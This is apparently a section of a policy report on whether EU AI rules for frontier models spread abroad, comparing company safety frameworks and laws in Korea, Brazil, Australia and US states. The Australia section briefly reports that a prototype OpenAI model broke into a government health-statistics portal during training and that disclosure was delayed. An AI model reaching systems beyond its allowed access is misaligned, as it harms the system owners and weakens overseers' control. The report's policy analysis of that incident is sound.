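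The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and 01.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five other signatories hadn't published one either. International promises alone therefore don't explain why American companies kept theirs. Pressure from customers, employees and governments at home may also have mattered.

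### Companies that signed and companies that didn't

The code does not appear to be the main reason companies have safety frameworks, because several companies that had not signed its safety chapter have them too. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Seven of them had signed the chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five were Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

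METR also recorded which elements each framework contained. Combining its results with the Commission's list gives these totals:

| Element of the framework | Signatories (out of 7) | Others (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 7 | 4 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 7 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 4 |
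| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 5 | 2 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 5 | 4 |

The signatories' frameworks are somewhat more complete, but with only twelve companies, one or two decisions can change the comparison. The difference may also predate the code, since the signatories include the companies that had worked on such policies longest. Four of the five other companies had made a commitment on halting development, potentially the most expensive promise, compared with four of the seven signatories. Meta's framework, for instance, calls for stopping development if a model reaches the framework's critical risk threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk.

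METR recorded only whether a commitment was present, which is an easy standard to meet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, although both had signed the code. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

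The detailed results are more useful for detecting European influence, because some of the lowest scores are in areas where the code goes beyond developers' previous practice. The code commits signatories to looking for risks beyond the four it names, but most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks. It also calls for measurable limits on acceptable risk, and every company scored below 25 percent on these. It suggests putting a senior executive in charge of monitoring systemic risk, but the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero.

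Stelling and colleagues could score only what companies had published, and a signatory may have given the AI Office a fuller document. The scores also date from only five months after the final code, when the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's duties. Still, if the code had quickly raised standards worldwide, the improvement should have been easiest to see in these areas. Instead, some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

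### Separate documents for regulators

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had two documents, one setting out the company's own safety policy and another written to satisfy the law.

OpenAI (2026) announced its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May of that year, adding that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The new document names both laws it is meant to satisfy, serving as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal, industry practice and two sets of voluntary standards.

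OpenAI wrote some of the newer document's text before the final code appeared. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined a "High" biological or chemical capability as one that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The newer document uses almost the same wording for the second of its three risk tiers, and its third tier repeats the older definition of a "Critical" capability. When OpenAI had to describe its risk tiers to regulators, it relabelled these existing definitions.

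Other parts clearly come from Europe. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, with exceptions that closely follow the code. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A separate American company is responsible for compliance in California. The reporting promise and the Irish board's role would probably not exist without EU law, but OpenAI limits the promise to models that are subject to the AI Act and the board's role to Europe.

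The limit is only partial, because OpenAI's descriptions of how it assesses risks, secures model weights and responds to incidents apply to the models the document covers, wherever the customers are. If a six-monthly review for the EU uncovered a serious problem with a model, OpenAI would probably fix it for Americans too.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026. It described the framework as covering that law "and other regulatory requirements", without mentioning the EU. It also wrote that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version of a policy first published in 2023, remains voluntary. Anthropic says on its page about voluntary commitments that this policy may go beyond the law or differ from it.

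A company that keeps its own policy and its commitments under the EU code in separate documents can more easily change the policy without breaking a legal promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's obligations under the code did not change. The second document is also a reason to doubt a Brussels effect, because a company that had fully absorbed the European standard into its own policy would have less need for a separate document.

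### Harmful manipulation

Coverage of harmful manipulation may owe more to the code than the other changes do. It is one of the four risks that signatories must always consider, and most developers had not been treating it as a severe risk. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation or persuasion among the main risks their frameworks covered.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 version, but included harmful manipulation in a new document for regulators in May 2026. California's law doesn't require this, since its definition of catastrophic risk centres on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits by itself, and loss of control. The EU code is by far the most likely explanation, because OpenAI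 names it as a reason for the new document and had recently chosen to remove persuasion from its own policy.

But OpenAI has added very little on manipulation. It sets three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for this one, although the code calls for measurable tiers for all four. It describes its approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it before. Judging by the public version, the code has led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again but has not clearly changed what OpenAI does about it. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

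Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, when it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its main framework. This was a more substantial change than a new heading in a compliance document. Google had signed the code, and the threshold's wording matches it, so the code may have influenced the decision or its timing. However, Google DeepMind presented the threshold as the product of its own research on how AI systems manipulate people, and the idea was not new to the industry, since OpenAI had tracked persuasion in 2023. Google DeepMind could therefore have made the same decision without the code.

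Anthropic also signed the code. When it announced its compliance framework, it listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control, but not manipulation. Three signatories of the same chapter therefore treated manipulation in three different ways, at least in public.

Covering risks to fundamental rights would be an even more distinctive sign of European influence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the code should look for risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights beyond the four it names. OpenAI's document for regulators covers only those four. Cohere and Nvidia do include unlawful discrimination, but this may not reflect European influence, since Nvidia hasn't signed the code and discrimination is also illegal in the United States.

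### Foreign companies also shape European rules

The code resembles American companies' policies because much of it came from those policies. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it wrote that the code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI said that signing reinforced safety and transparency measures it had pioneered over several years. Both companies benefit from looking like leaders, but the dates support their statements.

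Stelling had also co-written a study in April 2025 that compared the safety measures in the third draft of the code with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. Most of the safety measures therefore had some precedent in the industry by the time the code was nearly finished. A relevant passage doesn't show that a company was fully meeting a measure, however, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

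The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) later compared the code's measures on decision-making and responsibility with five companies' frameworks. Two of the frameworks, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025, predate the final code, so a close match in either would not show that the company had copied it.

Writing about the Brussels effect more generally, the researcher Matti Ylönen has pointed out that foreign firms help to shape the EU rules they later follow. The companies' objections to the demand for error-free training data are one example. In 2022 OpenAI also told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, arguing against proposals that could have placed heavier duties on general-purpose models. The companies' own policies later gave the code's drafters a working model, so a company's existing practice can become a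 European rule.

A rule based on what companies already do can still affect those companies, because they might otherwise have stopped. Anthropic said California's law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. The EU code could do the same. Suppose Larkfield, the invented Canadian developer, had tested its models for dangerous capabilities since 2023 and planned to stop in 2027 to save money. If it kept testing because the AI Office expected it, and sold the same tested models in Canada, Canadians would benefit from the European rule even though Larkfield was testing before the rule existed.

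A de facto effect of this kind is hard to detect because it produces no visible change. The only evidence would be developers dropping practices that no law required while keeping similar ones that the code covered. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is at least consistent with that pattern. But California's law overlaps with much of the code, so even a clear pattern would not show which of the two was responsible.

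### AI products that companies kept out of Europe

Developers have also responded to European law by launching products later in Europe or not at all. The best-known cases began before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and the companies mostly blamed other laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after the US and UK | GDPR |
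| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed it in June 2024 and launched a limited version in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Reached iPhones about five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text | Meta's licence excluded European developers from September 2024 | Mainly GDPR |

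Apple said in June 2024 that the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its software to other companies in ways that could compromise privacy and security. The European rollout of Apple Intelligence fits that explanation quite well. Apple let Europeans use it on Macs months before it did on iPhones and iPads. The Commission had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. If the AI Act had been the obstacle, the type of device should have made no difference.

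Meta gave a vaguer reason for withholding its multimodal models, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The underlying dispute was over training on Europeans' personal data. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which had kept a privacy law nearly identical to the GDPR, saying that it faced less uncertainty from the regulator there. So the way regulators applied the law seems to have mattered more than its text.

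Meta denied a licence for its multimodal Llama models to people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. An American company could therefore offer European customers a service built on a model that its European competitors could not license. Every model in the Llama 4 family, released in April 2025, was multimodal, so the restriction covered the entire generation.

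The AI Act doesn't necessarily explain every delayed release in Europe. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU, Britain and Switzerland about two months later. The Act doesn't cover Britain or Switzerland, so it can't be the whole reason for the delay.

These cases show that even the largest companies can realistically withhold a product from Europe, although most of the products eventually launched there. They tend to be evidence against a Brussels effect, because the company left its product unchanged elsewhere while Europeans waited. They are weaker evidence of how developers will respond to the AI Act. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the role of regulation, since disappointed European customers may press their governments to relax it.

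### Companies that cite the AI Act

The largest dataset on the Act's influence mostly concerns ordinary businesses that use AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) examined 2,972 companies using a survey the Foundation developed with UNESCO. The researchers gave more weight to industries where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, favoured large companies within each industry, and aimed for roughly 60 percent of the companies to be from developed markets.

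A language model then filled in the survey from each company's public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies, with instructions to record an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This method should prevent the model from crediting companies with policies they only hint at, but it doesn't show whether companies follow the policies they publish.

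About 13 percent of the companies said they adhered to a formal framework for governing AI. The report gives the share as 28.7 percent in one place, but it also says that nearly nine in ten companies made no such commitment, which fits only the lower number. Of the companies with a framework, 53 percent cited the EU AI Act. The next most common were a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (12 percent) and international technical standards (10 percent).

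The most widely noticed figure was that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant. However, each percentage is a share of the previous group. Thirteen percent of the 2,972 companies in the sample is about 386, 53 percent of those is about 205, and 47 percent of those is about 96, or roughly 3 percent of the sample. About a third of the 96 are American.

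Many of these companies may simply be obeying the law. The Act can bind companies headquartered outside the EU, as Hajdari later explains in a Euronews article that opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The American companies citing it were mainly technology and healthcare firms with substantial European business, so their citations are at least as much evidence of the Act's extraterritorial reach as of a de facto effect.

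The Thomson Reuters Foundation takes the Act's lead over voluntary frameworks as a sign that companies are more likely to follow binding rules. That interpretation is plausible, but if it is right, the figures are weaker evidence that the rules have spread to places where they aren't binding.

Citing the Act is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. A bank could mention the Act in its annual report without changing any of its software, or apply the Act only to its Paris branch. It could also have tested its systems for years and begun describing the tests in European terms because investors recognised those terms. The survey would record the same answer in all three cases. Peukert and colleagues compared websites' practices before and after the GDPR, but the survey makes no such comparison for companies and the Act.

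The Foundation's other findings suggest that practice often lags behind policy. Only 2.7 percent of all the companies publicly reported a formal register of their AI models, which a company would need to determine which systems a law covers. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari. The Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so these companies weren't necessarily breaking any law.

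Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, possibly because companies that disclose enough to mention a foreign law tend to disclose more about everything else. An opinion article in The Brussels Times used the data to argue that it was too early to write off the Brussels effect. But it conceded that the real test was whether people affected by AI can find out when a company is using it and challenge harmful results, rather than whether company policies mention the Act. The Foundation's survey of company documents can't measure that.

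## Whether other countries are copying the European rules

A government that imitates the AI Act can copy its risk tiers for uses of AI, its duties on general-purpose models, or both. The risk tiers ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and attach duties to others that the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring software. Foreign legislators have copied the risk tiers more often than the model duties, so a European-style AI law in another country often has little effect on frontier developers.

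### How a European law leads to a similar one abroad

Siegmann and Anderljung expected most copying of AI rules to happen through what they call the blueprint channel, in which a government with a problem borrows a solution the EU has already put into law. They thought this likely for AI because other governments had similar worries, the EU was among the first to write rules, and it planned to promote them abroad.

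Political science distinguishes between learning, where a government copies a law that has proved successful, and imitation, where it copies one before its results are known. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, so any country that copied them earlier was imitating. A government can also learn from a law and decide not to copy it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report from September 2026 that describes the Act as a blueprint that has become a cautionary tale.

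European rules can also spread through international bodies, which put them into standards or agreements that many countries then adopt. The EU has traditionally had a lot of influence at the International Organization for Standardization, partly because American standard-setting is more fragmented. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that the EU might have less influence over AI standards, because the United States and China had begun to treat them as a matter of national security and because the EU's preference for strict rules could leave it outvoted.

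Bradford stressed the route of local pressure, in which companies that already comply with the European rules lobby at home for rules that bind their domestic rivals too. After the GDPR took effect, for example, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for a similar American law, though it is unclear how hard their companies lobbied for one. With frontier models, this route requires a country to have one developer that complies and a domestic competitor that doesn't. Few countries have even one frontier developer. In Australia, for example, OpenAI has no local rival that it would want the rules to bind. Even in a country without its own developers, though, legislators may find a rule easier to pass when developers already follow it, because it adds little to their costs.

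Finally, the EU can attach conditions to trade or market access, as it does when it eases data transfers to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. The AI Act has no equivalent, so copying it would not make it easier for Korean developers to sell in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought this route unlikely for AI. Candidates for EU membership, such as Albania, are an exception.

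For frontier models, the EU rules can spread mainly as a blueprint for other countries' own laws and through international bodies. But a country that only uses these models has less reason to copy the rules. If developers evaluate a model and guard its weights because the EU requires it, people in Chile benefit without a Chilean law, as long as they use the same model. The Chilean government doesn't receive the developers' incident reports and Model Reports, though, because those go to the AI Office. A country in this position would probably gain most from requiring developers to notify its own government.

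A similar law in another country isn't enough to show a de jure effect, so Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking who acted first and tracing how the European rule could have influenced that country.

### South Korea's mixture of sources

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both uses of AI and frontier models. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, seven months after the EU adopted its own law, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the act as following the EU's law and a similar one in Colorado.

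South Korea's rules on particular uses of AI look quite similar to the EU's. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment and decisions about public services as high-impact areas. The EU's high-risk list also covers education and public services. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of high-impact AI must provide for human oversight, document their safety measures and try to assess the effects on fundamental rights. EU law requires certain organisations to carry out a similar assessment.

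IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* also gives direct evidence of influence, reporting that the law's concepts and duties drew on international discussions, including the EU's Act. An analysis published by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds similarities to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act too. Korea's law uses the Canadian bill's term "high-impact" rather than the EU's "high-risk". Korea may therefore have borrowed from a bill that never became law. The Canadian bill lapsed less than two weeks after Korea passed its own.

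Korea also left out the EU's outright bans. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists emotion recognition at work and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet among the practices the EU bans.

The duties on frontier models are in Article 32. Operators have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. This is close to what Article 55 of the EU's Act requires. But the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains that a system has to meet three conditions before these duties apply:

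- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The Korean compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and exceeding it isn't enough to trigger duties under Article 32. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would presumably have a systemic-risk model in Europe but no Article 32 duties in Korea. Korea's threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used 10^26 operations as the level at which developers of most large models had to report to the US government. Korean officials may have had their own reasons for choosing that figure, but they didn't copy the EU's.

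Korea also has no counterpart to the EU's copyright policy or training-data summary. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the law covers only high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI. Officials presented the safety duties as a world first, which is accurate only because the EU, whose safety duties had applied since August 2025, isn't a country.

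South Korea's penalties are much weaker than the EU's. A company can be fined up to 30 million won if it fails to notify users that they are dealing with AI, doesn't appoint a required local representative, or ignores a ministry order to stop or correct something. On the IAPP's account, then, neglecting a risk assessment wouldn't lead directly to a fine, but ignoring an order to fix the problem could. Thirty million won is about $20,000 at the exchange rate used in the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

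Korea isn't yet collecting even these small fines in most cases. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines temporarily (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year, with exceptions for cases of serious harm, such as deaths.

Korean politicians are already trying to change the law. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The European Commission can also designate models, but the bill's sponsors cited new threats from high-performance models as their reason. Another bill would establish that developers may use training data that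 isn't personal information, whereas the EU's priority is that they respect copyright opt-outs. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that a national strategy committee decided in November that the government should generally amend this and other existing laws before writing new ones. Any stricter rules for frontier models may therefore be added to the Basic Act.

### Vietnam, Brazil, Chile and Japan

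Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, the EU's term for checking that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Vietnam has therefore borrowed mainly from the Act's treatment of AI systems as products with different levels of risk.

Siegmann and Anderljung reported in 2022 that the member of Brazil's lower house responsible for an earlier AI bill called the EU's efforts the bill's main inspiration. Even so, the bill was quite unlike the European plan, because it left most of the work to existing regulators.

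The Brazilian Senate passed a different bill in December 2024 that is much closer to the AI Act. It bans some uses and places duties on high-risk ones. It also has separate requirements for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk, whose developers would have to document their safety tests and publish a summary of their training data. The term "systemic risk" and the public summary are distinctive parts of the EU's rules, so this match is better evidence of copying than Korea's general duty to assess risks. The bill also goes beyond the Act by giving copyright owners a right to payment when developers use their works to train commercial systems. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

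Greenleaf cites Chile as an example of a country emulating the AI Act. The Chilean government's bill, introduced in May 2024, divides AI systems into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's original proposal did. The bill was still before the legislature at the end of 2025.

Japan has not copied the EU's risk tiers or its special duties for large models. Its AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, contains neither, and it has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, and it expects them to cooperate.

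Japan has followed Europe in other fields but has not copied the AI Act's duties. After Japan strengthened its privacy law, the EU granted it an adequacy decision, which lets personal data move freely from the EU to Japan. The AI Act offers no similar reward, but that can't fully explain Japan's choice, because Japan passed a smartphone law resembling the Digital Markets Act without one. On AI, the Japanese government mainly wanted to speed up adoption and research, and copying the EU's duties would not obviously have helped.

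### Australia's plan after an OpenAI breach

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health-statistics portal during training. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November, the government announced that it would introduce legislation covering frontier AI companies.

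As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan, companies would have to:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

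The list looks a lot like the safety chapter of the EU code, which had appeared sixteen months before the announcement and which Australian officials would certainly have known about. But the breach explains the announcement's timing far better than the code does. On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting dangerous behaviour by AI systems.

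The government also chose not to present the plan as European, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia a "first mover". As Piper Alderman points out, the announcement did not mention copyright or training-data transparency, and these are the subjects on which the EU's rules are most distinctive.

Some details also differ from the EU code. Under the code, developers normally find their own independent evaluators, whereas in Australia the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model they developed from causing harm. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have no such offence.

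If the code had any influence, it was probably on the choice of duties. Australian officials needed a set of rules quickly, and the EU had one that OpenAI already accepted. But they could have found similar duties in American laws or developers' own frameworks. The draft bill should provide better evidence, because it will need definitions, reporting deadlines and a threshold. By mid-November, the government had not announced any of these or a starting date.

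The rules that countries have adopted or proposed for frontier models differ considerably:

| | Status | Compute threshold | Duties on frontier models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force | 10^25, which creates a presumption | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | In force, with most fines suspended | 10^26, plus two other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report results to the ministry | 30 million won |
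| Brazil | Passed by the Senate only | No fixed figure | Document tests, publish a training-data summary | 50 million reais per violation |
| Japan | In force | None | None specific to these models | None |
| Australia | Announced | Undecided | Six proposed duties, including incident reports and independent evaluation | Undecided |

### Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain once seemed likely to have laws on powerful AI models by now. Canada's bill of June 2022 would have regulated high-impact AI systems, and in 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. Disagreement over AI was only part of the reason. The bill also contained a disputed reform of privacy law, and the government was close to collapse.

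Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still had no such law in autumn 2026. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes Britain as resisting a rush to regulate AI, while the Trump administration was removing regulatory barriers in the United States.

Britain passed a competition law similar to the Digital Markets Act in 2024, so its reluctance over AI doesn't reflect a general refusal to adopt European ideas. It is also one of the few countries with a leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind in London. If companies that already complied with EU rules pushed hard for similar rules locally, Britain would have been a good place to see it. But Google, which has signed the code, has little reason to want the same duties in British law, because it has no British rival of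 similar size that escapes the EU's rules.

### A European model or an exchange between regulators

The political scientist Ben Crum thinks that asking whether the AI Act will become the global standard starts from the wrong theory. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", an idea developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It applies when several governments face the same problem and none of them knows the best answer or can set the rules for everyone. The governments share broad goals but try different methods, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work. Their laws may become more alike over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ.

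Crum places the two theories at different points on a spectrum. At one end, other countries accept the EU as the rule-setter. Under experimentalism, the EU and other countries influence each other equally.

Crum has two main reasons for favouring experimentalism. The first is about the market. Internet platforms become more useful as more people join them, so a few companies dominate and tend to run one service worldwide. Crum argues that customers can switch between AI models more easily than between platforms, and that companies can adapt AI applications for each country. He therefore expects a fragmented market, without the indivisibility that the de facto effect requires.

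This argument is more convincing for applications, such as a car's driving software, than for frontier models, which only a few companies train and which are harder to divide between markets.

Crum's second reason is that the Act is unfinished. It requires companies to assess and document risks but leaves many of the standards for later. It also splits supervision between national authorities, which oversee most high-risk uses, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Crum thinks other governments are unlikely to copy the whole Act, although they might copy well-defined parts, such as the bans.

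This prediction has been only partly right so far. Countries have copied pieces of the Act, but Korea left out the bans and adopted the open-ended duty to assess risks. A duty to write a safety framework may be easy to copy because it leaves so much undecided. The Australian government could propose one within two months of learning about the breach, without first deciding which tests a model has to pass.

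Chatham House, a research institute in London, took a more hopeful view in August 2025, calling the code a "playbook" for other governments. It meant the drafting process as much as the code's contents, because other governments could learn from the mistakes and successes of that process. Chatham House wanted the AI Office to publish an account of the problems it had met, such as how to keep a consultation open without overcrowding it and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies.

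This position is closer to Crum's than the word "playbook" suggests. On both views, governments will learn from Europe without necessarily adopting its laws. The views differ mainly on how much Europe will learn in return.

The Chatham House view would gain support if a foreign regulator used the code's particular solutions or asked its drafters for advice. For example, if Australia's bill named the same four risks as the code, or required a Model Report before release, that would be hard to explain unless the code had influenced it. For a full Brussels effect, other countries would have to go further, adopting the EU's rules largely intact and keeping them in line with later European changes.

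Experimentalism predicts that countries will borrow from one another in several directions. Korea's combination of a European structure, a Canadian term and an American number fits that prediction well. The support would be stronger if the EU changed its rules because of another country's experience, for instance by raising its compute threshold after Korea's had worked better, or by sending government evaluators into developers' offices after Australia had tried it.

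However, experimentalism is an easier theory to satisfy than the Brussels effect, since almost any mixture of influences seems to fit it. Its more demanding claim is that governments learn from results, but there have been few to learn from because the Commission's enforcement powers are new and most Korean fines are suspended. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, Korea was imitating other governments when it wrote its law, and could not have done otherwise. The Australian case also suggests that a government may learn more from an incident on its own computers than from another country's regulator.

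### The EU's efforts in international bodies

The EU has several ways to promote its approach without persuading each country to pass a law. One is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in 2024 and connects the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The AI Office represents the EU, and the other founding members include Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Chatham House suggested that the AI Office share with the network what it had learned from the code.

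The network is better suited to spreading testing methods than laws. Its members can agree on how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks while disagreeing about whether developers should have to run the test. A shared test would make the EU's rules easier to follow elsewhere. But the AI Office is one of several members designing it, and Britain and America have run institutes that test AI models since 2023.

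Chatham House also recommended working through the OECD, which runs a voluntary reporting system for AI developers under the G7's Hiroshima process. In October 2023, more than a year before the first draft of the EU code, the G7 published a code of conduct asking developers of advanced AI to test their models, secure them and report on incidents. A country whose rules resemble the EU's may therefore be following the G7 code, which the EU helped to negotiate.

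Greenleaf counts two other agreements as routes for European influence: the OECD's AI principles and a convention from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. If a country passes a law to implement either one, he considers this an indirect Brussels effect. But these agreements set out general principles. They set no compute threshold and require no Model Report, so they have had limited effect on frontier developers.

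At the Paris summit in February 2025, all EU members and China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused to. Crum points out that the statement shared many of the AI Act's concerns but didn't mention the Act as a major source of inspiration.

After the incidents of summer 2026, the EU put more effort into an international agreement. It backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway to create a body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries had signed by early October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said she would keep seeking an agreement despite opposition from the United States, where President Trump had called the existential risks from AI a "hoax".

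The Commission saw a better chance in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought working with Congress could help but would take time.

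An international monitoring body could give other governments some of the information that developers now send only to Brussels. A treaty creating such a body would not be a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, even if the EU wrote most of it. The EU is responding to other countries' proposals as well as making its own. Canada, which never passed its AI bill, has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. In November 2026, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support it.

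## Whether American frontier AI laws follow Europe

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so American law is the most important test of whether European rules spread. A developer can avoid EU duties by keeping a model out of Europe, but it can't easily escape the law of the place where its staff and laboratories are. If American legislators copied the EU's rules, they would govern how the leading companies build models for everyone. If legislators wrote similar rules for other reasons, European law might be largely redundant, because the companies would have to behave much the same way without it.

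### One text in three states

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and commissioned a report from a group of experts. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the vetoed bill included a "kill switch" for shutting models down and duties on companies that supply computing power, neither of which is in SB 53.

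Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

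Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the other two laws.

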